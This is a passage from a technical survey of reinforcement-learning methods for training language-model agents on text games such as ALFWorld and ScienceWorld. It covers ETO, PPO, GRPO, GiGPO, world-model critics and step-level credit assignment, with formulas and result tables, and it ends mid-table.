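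$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l \mid u)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new policy stays to it. At first the two policies are identical, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for ALFWorld. If training then makes the success twice as likely and the failure half as likely, the loss falls to 0.41.

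The formula comes from direct preference optimization, a method for training chat models on human preferences. The derivation starts from the goal of maximising reward while staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the best policy under that goal, an episode's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the task. Subtracting the rewards of two episodes of the same task cancels this term. ETO therefore needs no critic or learned reward model, only pairs of episodes with different rewards.

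Song and colleagues compared ETO with other ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ALFWorld numbers are success rates, and the ScienceWorld numbers are average scores out of 100 that include partial credit.

| Training | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert imitation | 60.0 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| Expert imitation plus own successes | 62.9 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
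| Expert imitation, then PPO | 22.1 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| Expert imitation, then ETO | 68.6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |

ETO's clearest gain was 12 points on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. On the unseen ALFWorld games, it completed only seven more games than expert imitation did. Training on the agent's own successes added little, probably because the agent already had expert episodes for the same tasks.

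Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On ScienceWorld, scores started to decline after the third round. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third rounds the agent did worse than it had before ETO. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert episodes.

ETO also needs a reasonably competent starting policy. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Song and colleagues tried it without expert episodes, using pairs of the model's own attempts. The average score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Filtered imitation instead raised it to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2. If most attempts are poor, a pair may only teach the model which of two bad episodes to avoid.

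Another weakness of ETO is that it lowers the probability of a failed episode as a whole. An agent may find the egg, heat it and then put it in the wrong place, and the loss penalizes the correct steps too. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding the first bad action and pairing only what follows it.

### PPO and the critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) alternates between collecting new attempts and updating the policy on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, write its objective for whole episodes as

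$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens in episode $i$, and $A_{i,t}$ is the advantage of token $t$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the episode. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The "clip" function limits this change to keep one lucky episode from changing the policy too much. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once it is more than 20% more likely than it was under the weights that produced the episode.

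The advantage comes from a critic. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no discount, the critic estimates the chance of success from the current point. Suppose the critic's estimate is 40% before the agent opens a cabinet and 70% once a bowl comes into view. Opening the cabinet then has an advantage of about 0.3, although no reward has arrived yet.

The critic is usually another large network, so training needs more memory and computing. It also has to learn from the same rare rewards as the policy, and its early estimates can be badly wrong. In experiments by Song and colleagues, PPO reduced the success rate on unseen ALFWorld games from 67.2% to 29.1%. They blame the instability of reinforcement learning, which they say ALFWorld's binary reward makes worse.

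Other results are more favorable to PPO. *RAGEN* compares it with GRPO, a method without a critic, on a model with half a billion parameters. PPO lasted longer before collapsing in Bandit, a choice between two options with uncertain rewards, and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes around a grid. GRPO was more stable in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses ice and sometimes slides in the wrong direction. These random slips probably make it hard for a critic to predict success.

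### GRPO and groups of attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with other attempts at the same task. The policy makes $G$ attempts from the same starting state, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the whole group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO uses this number for every token in the attempt and otherwise keeps PPO's objective. Many versions also add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

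Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Training makes everything in the two successes more likely and everything in the six failures less likely. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which gives slightly smaller advantages.)

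Rare outcomes get the most weight. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure has an advantage of −2.65.

GRPO gives every step in an episode the same advantage, so the useless steps in a successful attempt get +1.73 along with the useful ones. GiGPO and other step-level methods try to fix this. The GRPO objective also divides by the length of each episode, so an agent that wanders until the step limit gets less correction per token than one that fails quickly.

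GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it needs a simulator that can return to the same start. This is easy for a text game and harder for a physical robot. *AgentGym-RL*, a framework for training agents in several environments, compares GRPO with REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across a whole batch of different tasks. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO reached 75% on TextCraft and 93% on BabyAI, against 28% and 70% for REINFORCE++. With the seven-billion-parameter model, GRPO's lead shrank to 16 and 8 points. Batch-wide normalisation gives a success on an easy task as much credit as a success on a hard one, which may explain some of the difference.

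### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts have the same outcome, every advantage is 0. For a task with success rate $p$, the chance of a usable group, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate on the task | Usable groups of 8 | Usable groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |
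| 98% | 15% | 48% |

In a batch of 128 tasks with a 2% success rate, the policy would learn from only about 19 groups of eight episodes. At 20%, it would learn from about 107. Larger groups help, but groups of 32 take four times as many episodes.

Warm-up raises $p$ before reinforcement learning starts. A few demonstrations can teach the command format and the usual order of steps, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them. Micheli and Fleuret used their 42 demonstrations to start with a success rate above zero. *Pangu-Agent* reports that supervised training on successful episodes, followed by reinforcement learning, gave its largest gains on ALFWorld and two BabyAI tasks.

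In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) show how much the results of reinforcement learning can depend on the model's starting point. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, began with a success rate near zero in both WebShop and ScienceWorld. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 34.4% in WebShop. In ScienceWorld it stayed near zero even after extensive training, so they warmed the model up on expert demonstrations. A drawback of warm-up is that it can also change how well the agent does in other environments.

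Another remedy is to order tasks from easy to hard. If the agent starts with tasks that it completes about 20% of the time, most groups are usable, and the skills it learns on them, such as naming objects correctly, may raise its success rate on harder tasks. As its success rate on the easy tasks approaches 98%, they stop being useful and harder ones should replace them. To rank tasks by difficulty, one can run the starting policy several times on each or count the steps each requires.

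### Embodied Planner-R1

Embodied Planner-R1 shows how much a terminal reward can improve a model that already succeeds fairly often. In *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without demonstrations, using only a terminal reward, with no bonus for correct formatting and no penalty for length. At each training step, the model made five attempts at each of 128 tasks, with up to 30 commands per attempt. It could also send "done" when it thought a task was complete or impossible.

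The advantages are the same as in GRPO, with groups of five. One change is that the probability ratio and clipping apply to all of a step's reasoning and its command together, instead of to each token. This ratio can change quickly. For example, if each of 50 tokens becomes 1% more likely, their joint probability rises by 64%.

The untrained model completed about 31% of ALFWorld games. If every task had that success rate, 84% of groups of five would be usable, so training could begin without a warm-up. All results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

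| Training | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 32.1 | 28.0 | 16.1 |
| Expert imitation | 80.7 | 79.1 | 68.8 | 55.7 |
| ETO | 84.3 | 79.9 | 55.1 | 57.3 |
| Embodied Planner-R1 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 83.7 | 76.2 |

On ALFWorld, the trained model failed one of the 140 seen games and five of the 134 unseen ones. During ScienceWorld training, the average episode length fell from 20 steps to 12.5, and invalid commands had almost disappeared after 50 training steps. The reward did not directly depend on whether commands were valid, but an agent that sends fewer invalid ones has more of its 30 steps left for the task.

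Much of Embodied Planner-R1's advantage over ETO may come from running more training episodes. It ran 640 per training step, so within six steps it had run more than Song and colleagues did for ETO in their single pass over 3,321 ALFWorld tasks. Its episodes also came from the current policy, while ETO kept reusing a fixed set of expert episodes.

The main ScienceWorld results use all five of the simulator's simplifications. Fei and colleagues also trained without them, so the agent had to walk between rooms and open containers itself. The average reward took nearly 100 training steps to reach 0.6, compared with about 50 in the simplified version, and levelled off at about 0.82 instead of 0.88. The simplified version is a natural place to start an easy-to-hard sequence, but these were two separate runs, so they do not show whether an agent would benefit from moving from one version to the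 other.

### AgentGym-RL and longer episodes

*AgentGym-RL* uses a training schedule, ScalingInter-RL, that starts with a low limit on the number of steps in an episode and raises it in stages. The software runs each environment as a separate server with commands for resetting, observing and acting, so many copies can run at once.

The schedule is meant to keep training runs from collapsing. In a question-answering task with a search engine, training with a limit of 10 steps per episode went well at first, but the agent then began to repeat itself and its reward fell. A limit of 5 steps was stable but too short for harder questions. ScalingInter-RL used limits of 5, 8 and 10, changing every 100 training steps. The short first stage rewards the agent for acting efficiently, and the longer stages let it explore.

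With this schedule, Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.7% on BabyAI, 91.0% on TextCraft and 57.0% on ScienceWorld. Ordinary GRPO reached 92.2% on BabyAI and 89.0% on TextCraft, so most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning rather than the schedule. On the search task, the schedule raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.3%. Six other versions of the schedule scored between 36.8% and 39.1%, which suggests the exact limits matter little.

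A low starting success rate does not always prevent learning. *AgentGym-RL* reports a rise from 1.5% to 50.5% on ScienceWorld, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had made no progress without a warm-up. At 1.5%, at most about 11% of groups of eight would be usable. Successes cluster on the easier tasks, so the success rate for each task type is a better guide than the overall average.

After training, the agent still made some basic errors in ScienceWorld. In one failed episode, it recalled facts instead of carrying out the experiment and stopped exploring too early by focusing on a single animal.

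### The Echo Trap

A training run can also fail after a promising start. *RAGEN* calls it an "Echo Trap" when an agent repeats reasoning that earned rewards earlier until its attempts all look alike. In Bandit, the agent gave varied reasons for its choices at first, but later wrote nearly the same sentences every time. Similar attempts get similar rewards, so comparing them provides little signal for changing the policy.

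*RAGEN* recommends logging four quantities:

| Quantity | Useful learning | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises | Levels off early or falls |
| Standard deviation of rewards among attempts at one task | Falls as the agent masters tasks | Drops while many tasks are still unsolved |
| Entropy, or how varied the model's choices of words are | Declines steadily | Jumps or swings |
| Gradient norm, or the size of the proposed weight change | Stays within a narrow range | Spikes |

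A drop in the standard deviation of the reward is often the earliest sign of collapse. In FrozenLake with PPO, it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward collapsed only at step 90. But it also drops when an agent succeeds at nearly everything, and the FrozenLake agent was close to its best performance at step 40, so the standard deviation is hard to interpret without the average reward. Runs rarely recovered once the gradient norm spiked, so it is sensible to save the weights often and return to a version from before the spike.

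*RAGEN* addresses collapse with StarPO-S, which trains only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. StarPO-S also adds a critic, removes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. GRPO benefited less from this filtering. Collecting new attempts before every update worked better than reusing one batch for five or ten updates.

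These experiments mostly used a very small model in simple games with at most five turns. The warning signs are easy to log in ALFWorld too, but the step numbers and the best share of tasks to keep will probably differ.

### Reasoning that no longer depends on the task

Entropy can look normal while the agent's reasoning loses touch with its task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. For example, an agent might find a dozen ways to write "I should check the most likely places first", and use them whether it needs an egg, a book or a clean bowl. The wording varies, but it contains nothing about the task. If $X$ is the text that the agent has read and $Z$ is its reasoning, then

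$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety for a given input, which ordinary entropy logs measure. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ falls towards 0 while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high.

One can estimate the mutual information from the training episodes. For each piece of reasoning, the program computes how probable that reasoning is given each input in the batch, then checks whether the true input gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. If the share of correct matches falls towards that level, the reasoning no longer identifies the input. The batch should contain varied tasks, because good reasoning about two mugs in similar kitchens may well be almost identical.

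In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, this score fell well before the success rate did. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a modest correlation of 0.39 with final success, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The score is therefore more useful for warning of a decline than for predicting final success. Checking the format of the output could not replace it, because some runs kept almost perfect formatting while their reasoning did not depend on the input.

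The proposed cause is groups of attempts at the same task whose rewards vary little. Training objectives often include a penalty for leaving the reference policy and a bonus for entropy, and both affect every input in much the same way. When all the attempts at a task get the same reward, the rewards contribute nothing to the update, but these two terms still change the weights. To test this, Wang, Gui and colleagues split Sokoban tasks into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each. The agents reached 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest variance to the lowest.

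As a remedy, they rank tasks by reward variance at each update and train only on the highest-ranked tasks that together account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. For Qwen2.5-3B in Sokoban, this raised the best success rate during training from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO. In a separate Sokoban test, each update also took 26–41% less time because it used fewer tasks.

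Filtering can also hurt, as in one FrozenLake experiment with GRPO where it lowered the success rate by five points. The tasks there had similar reward variances, so the filter discarded useful data almost at random. A simple check before training is to divide the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. The result was 0.33 in that experiment but above 1.1 in two Sokoban experiments where filtering helped. FrozenLake's random slips on the ice also create differences in reward unrelated to the agent's choices. ALFWorld's text version has no such slips, so differences there come from the agent's sampled actions, though these still include lucky guesses about which cabinet to open.

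### Thought collapse in agents that see images

Vision-language agents can lose useful reasoning in a more obvious way. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-7B with PPO on a card game in which the agent must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. After some training, the model wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" for different cards and partial formulas. Reasoning also collapsed in a model with 13 billion parameters and in runs with twice as many training steps. Simpler card games, usually solvable within five steps, rarely caused the problem.

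A plausible explanation is that the reward depends only on the action, so nothing directly trains the reasoning before it. Wei and colleagues first used another vision-language model to score the reasoning and added the score to the reward. The agent earned higher rewards but did not complete more tasks. A low score marks reasoning as poor but doesn't supply a better version.

In Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), GPT-4o checks the agent's reasoning at every step and rewrites it where necessary. The agent learns to imitate the corrected reasoning, while PPO continues to train its actions. On the card game, GTR reached 17.5%, compared with 2.5% for PPO alone and 11.0% for imitating corrected reasoning without reinforcement learning. The GTR agent also outperformed GPT-4o itself, which reached 13.5% with a program to help it find formulas.

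The gain on ALFWorld was smaller in absolute terms. Wei and colleagues removed the text descriptions, so the agent worked only from images. The model had a 6% success rate before reinforcement learning, which fell to 4% with PPO alone and rose to 17% with GTR. These are the best results during training, so they may somewhat overstate performance. Another vision-language model, MiniGPT-4, reached 16% after supervised training on episodes from a scripted expert, so the GTR result mainly shows a way to avoid collapse when no such expert exists.

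The corrections had to be good and to continue throughout training. Without the program that finds formulas, GPT-4o's corrections no longer helped in the card game. Gradually reducing the weight of the corrections during training seemed to let the collapse return. Training the agent to imitate GPT-4o's actions as well as its reasoning also worked badly, because GPT-4o sometimes approved actions that did not match the reasoning.

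Calling an outside model at every step is slow and expensive. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) avoids this by merging earlier saved versions of the agent from the same training run and using the merged model as the teacher.

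## Assigning credit to single steps

An ALFWorld episode can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole episode, so one late mistake counts against every useful step before it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation that works for short episodes and becomes less informative as they get longer.

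Many of these errors cancel out over a long training run. If opening a certain drawer has no effect on the outcome, it appears in successes and failures alike, and the updates for and against it average out to roughly zero. But the averaging takes many episodes, because each outcome also depends on dozens of other choices. Step-level methods try to learn the same thing from fewer episodes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* that an episode records only its final outcome, so telling its steps apart requires labels for single steps, extra attempts from the middle of the episode, or states that recur exactly in several attempts.

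### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) designed group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) for long episodes in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. The method relies on recurring states. Attempts at the same task from the same starting point often pass through the same states, because agents return to places they have already visited or send commands that change nothing.

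GiGPO begins like GRPO, with a group of attempts (eight in these experiments) and an advantage $A^E$ for each whole episode. A program then finds every state that occurs more than once, whether in one attempt or in several, and collects the actions that the agent took there. For each of these actions it computes $R_t$, the discounted return from that step onwards. With a single reward of 1 at the end, $R_t$ is $\gamma^n$ in a successful attempt, where $n$ is the number of further actions the agent needed, and 0 in a failed one. The step advantage compares this return with the others from the same state $s$, and the total adds the two levels:

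$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R \text{ at } s)}{\text{std}(R \text{ at } s)}, \qquad A(a_t) = A^E + \omega A^S(a_t).$$

Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose two attempts at "put a clean bowl in cabinet" both reach countertop 1 with a dirty bowl in hand. In attempt A, the agent walks to a closed drawer, comes back to the countertop, goes to the sink, washes the bowl, walks to the cabinet and puts the bowl inside. In attempt B, it goes straight from the countertop to the cabinet, puts the dirty bowl away and never corrects the mistake. The countertop state therefore occurs three times. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the numbers are:

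| Action at the countertop | GRPO advantage | Discounted return | Step advantage | GiGPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first visit: `go to drawer 1` | +1.00 | 0.77 | +0.60 | +1.60 |
| A, second visit: `go to sinkbasin 1` | +1.00 | 0.86 | +0.81 | +1.81 |
| B: `go to cabinet 1` | −1.00 | 0 | −1.41 | −2.41 |

GRPO gives the trip to the drawer and the trip to the sink the same advantage. GiGPO gives the trip to the sink a slightly higher one, but only because discounting favours the action closer to success. The trip to the drawer still gets a large positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. The agent washes the bowl in a state that only attempt A reached, so there is nothing to compare that action with. Its step advantage is 0 and its total is +1.00, which is less than the total for the pointless trip to the drawer. With a group of eight attempts, more states recur, so fewer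 actions lack a comparison.

The results below are success rates averaged over three training runs, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| | GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| | GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PPO | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| | GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| | GiGPO | 90.2 | 75.2 |

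The gains over GRPO were about 13 points on ALFWorld and 9 to 11 on WebShop. With the larger model, the gain on ALFWorld's Pick Two tasks was 20 points. Removing either the step-level or the episode-level advantage lowered the results, so step comparisons do not replace the comparison of whole episodes. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds of a training step of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%.

GiGPO depends on how often states recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group occurred more than once. Early in training, more than a fifth occurred ten times or more, mostly because the agent went in circles or sent invalid commands. By training step 140, most states occurred six to eight times, because the eight attempts in a group followed nearly the same route. The agent probably learns less from the comparisons at that point, because it usually takes the same action in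 each shared state.

### When states are similar but not identical

Exact matching fails if two descriptions differ in an irrelevant detail. If there are no matches, every step advantage is 0 and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact matches with weights based on word overlap, in which rare words count for more. For each action, the method, ProxMO, subtracts a weighted average of the returns from other attempts at the same task. The weight of a state is proportional to $e^{\text{sim}/0.1}$, where $\text{sim}$ is its similarity to the current state, up to 1. A state with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

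With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProxMO scored 90.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.2% for GiGPO and 70.3% for GRPO. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 94.5%, 89.5% and 79.8%. Training took about 1% longer than with GRPO. ProxMO also raises the advantage of successes on hard tasks and reduces the penalty for failures on easy ones, but at the published settings this adjustment changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. Most of the gain probably comes from the similarity weights, and in Fang and colleagues' tests, removing them hurt performance more than removing the adjustment did.

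Word overlap is an imperfect measure of how similar two states are. "You pick up the clean bowl" and "You pick up the dirty bowl" differ by one word but call for different next actions. Matching on identical text can also group different states together, because the description of a countertop may be the same whether the bowl in the agent's hand is clean or dirty. HGPO, a method related to GiGPO, addresses this by using the agent's history when it groups states.

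### Estimating the chance of success at every turn

A critic can assign credit without any recurring states. With a final reward $R$ of 1 or 0 and no discount, its estimates are chances of success, because the value of a state is

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{success} \mid s_t) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{failure} \mid s_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid s_t).$$

A step's advantage is then the change in that probability, $V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. In the earlier example, finding a bowl raised the probability from 40% to 70%. Suppose it then drops to 20% when the agent puts the bowl away unwashed, and the episode ends in failure. The changes are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, so finding the bowl gets positive credit even though the episode failed. They add up to −0.4, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting estimate (0.4).

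The probability depends on the current policy. The 20% reflects how often this agent would notice its mistake and take the bowl out again, and the same state would have a higher value under a better agent. The critic therefore has to keep learning as the policy changes.

Because the critic's estimates can be wrong, PPO usually combines them with later evidence. It sums the changes in estimated value over the rest of the episode, weighting each later change by another factor of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, only the next change counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final outcome minus the current estimate, which avoids errors in later estimates but brings back the noise of a single episode's result.

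Many implementations apply PPO to single tokens, a habit from tasks with one question and one answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this makes estimation harder for the critic, because the text grows by one token at a time within the agent's response but by a whole block when the environment replies. Their version treats each complete response as one action, so all its tokens share one advantage and one clipping decision. The critic makes its estimate after the last token of the environment's text.

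Assigning credit by turn instead of by token also makes discounting usable. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, a reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its value. With the same factor per token, a reward 2,000 tokens away keeps about two billionths of its value, so token-level PPO needs $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ fixed at 1. Li and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well at the turn level.

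They tested the method on WebShop and Sokoban, but not on ALFWorld. The numbers are average rewards:

| Environment and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
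| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop, switching from tokens to turns added only 0.01 to 0.03, and avoiding collapse mattered more. The switch helped considerably in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GRPO collapsed on WebShop with long reasoning even with parts of its formula removed, and using more varied tasks in each batch only delayed the collapse. PPO was very sensitive to both of its learning rates, and the critic's had to be five to ten times the policy's.

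### Valuing actions the agent did not take

A critic helps PPO measure how well the agent's action turned out, but not whether a different command would have been better. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) presents WM-PPO, which compares possible commands using a world model, a model trained to predict what an environment will show after an action. The policy proposes four responses at each step. The world model predicts the simulator's reply to each distinct command, and the critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted situation.

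Before training with this method, Gao and colleagues tested whether the estimates were useful. They froze a partly trained PPO agent and changed only how it chose among four proposed commands in 274 ALFWorld games.

| How the agent chose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
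| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the true next state | 70.4% |

For the last row, they ran each command for one step in a copy of the game. Using predictions instead of copies gave most of the benefit. The critic also did more than identify commands that finished the task at once, since choosing such a command when one existed and otherwise taking a majority vote gave only 59.5%.

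The world model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the reply revealed new objects. In 71% of steps, the reply followed from what the agent had already seen, and the prediction matched it exactly 99.7% of the time. When the reply revealed new objects, such as the contents of an unopened cabinet, only 26% of predictions were exact. A model can't predict the contents of a closed cabinet with certainty, but it can learn that bowls are more often in cabinets than in the bathtub. Such guesses were useful, as the model gave a higher probability to places that held the target object than to places that didn't about 81% of the time.

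The critic was weak at ranking commands of similar value. Gao and colleagues played out 195 pairs of alternative commands several times each and found that the critic had ranked the better one higher in 57% of them. Accuracy rose to 71% in the quarter of pairs where its two estimates differed most. In 12 pairs, one command always led to success and the other never did, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

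WM-PPO therefore gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have proved reliable. In each round of training, the agent plays one main episode for each of 64 tasks. For each main episode it also plays three branches, which replay the same commands up to a random step, try a different command there and continue to the end. These branches show whether the command with the higher estimate really did better. WM-PPO sorts comparisons into three groups by the size of the gap between the estimates, and weights each group by

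$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05},\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of recent branch pairs in the group and $g$ is the average gain in real success from following the estimates. With 200 pairs and an average gain of 0.03, the weight is 0.5. A group with fewer than 20 pairs, or with no gain, has no influence.

If one of the four responses contains the preferred command, the weighted comparisons add an advantage of $+\frac{3}{4}w$ for that response and $-\frac{1}{4}w$ for each of the others. The average of the four estimates also becomes an extra training target for the critic. Ordinary PPO updates on real rewards continue throughout. After training, the agent acts without the world model or the critic.

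All the agents below started from the same version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had success rates of 27.0% on ALFWorld and 20.8% on ScienceWorld after a short PPO warm-up. The results are for agents that always choose their most probable response.

| Method | Training runs | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 160 episodes per round | 3 | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, 256 episodes per round | 3 | 83.1% | 43.8% |
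| PPO with branches but no predictions | 3 | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 59.5% | 35.2% |
| GiGPO | 1 | 78.1% | 38.4% |
| SO-PPO, which clips whole turns | 1 | 86.5% | 46.5% |
| WM-PPO | 3 | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO used about as many simulator steps as the smaller PPO run on ALFWorld and 13% more on ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, adding branches to PPO accounts for 15 points of WM-PPO's 24-point gain over PPO. On ScienceWorld, branches alone added only 1.5 points, and the predictions seem to account for most of WM-PPO's gain. At 82% of the ScienceWorld branch points, every continuation had the same final outcome, so real outcomes could not be used to rank the commands.

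On ALFWorld tasks that require heating, cooling or cleaning, the PPO agent put the object down too early in 41% of the episodes in which it had picked it up, compared with 17% for the WM-PPO agent. In ScienceWorld's "find a non-living thing" task, an agent that focuses on the air can keep playing but can't finish, because it can't move air into the box. The critics' estimates of the chance of success were 0.03 to 0.34 after this command and 0.54 to 0.80 after walking to the hallway. In real continuations, the agent succeeded in 0 of 24 attempts after focusing on the air and in 19 of 24 after walking to the hallway.

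### Subtasks, forecasts and expert actions

Dividing an episode into subtasks shortens the distance between an action and its reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEP-HRL, in which one language model plays three roles. It names the next subtask, chooses commands for that subtask, and keeps a short summary of progress in place of the full history. The role that chooses commands gets a reward of 1 for the step that completes a subtask, and each role has its own critic.

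With Mistral-7B, STEP-HRL reached 96.4% on seen and 97.0% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.0% and 74.8% for GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method. On ScienceWorld it scored 80.3 and 75.2, compared with GLIDER's 67.3 and 65.1. Training required expert episodes, which another language model, DeepSeek, divided into subtasks and summarised. The model beat the earlier methods just by imitating these episodes, before any reinforcement learning, so the better training data and shorter inputs may matter more than the credit assignment.

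CoPE, a method from Yu and colleagues, gives each step its own training target without estimating the step's value. It adds a second task to GRPO, in which the model learns to predict the next several actions from each point in a successful attempt. The targets also include any unnecessary actions the agent took. On ScienceWorld, CoPE was up to twice as sample-efficient as GRPO. The prediction task added 11% to the time per training step, but shorter episodes saved more time than that.

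If expert episodes are available, training can also reward each step for matching the expert. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, using the cooking simulator Robotouille, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 70% success on long tasks. They assume that each task has one shortest solution, so the chance of completing it in the fewest steps is the product of the chances of choosing the expert's action at each step. An agent that chooses the expert's action 95% of the time would complete a ten-step task in the fewest steps in about 60% of attempts. The assumption fits ALFWorld poorly because an expert that knows where the bowl is can walk straight to it, while an agent without that knowledge has to search, and its first few guesses would count as mistakes even if they were reasonable.

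### Costs and requirements

According to *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), methods of credit assignment often depend on repeated states, learned estimators or outside judges. For the methods above, the main requirements are:

| Method | Extra computing | Repeated states | Demands on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
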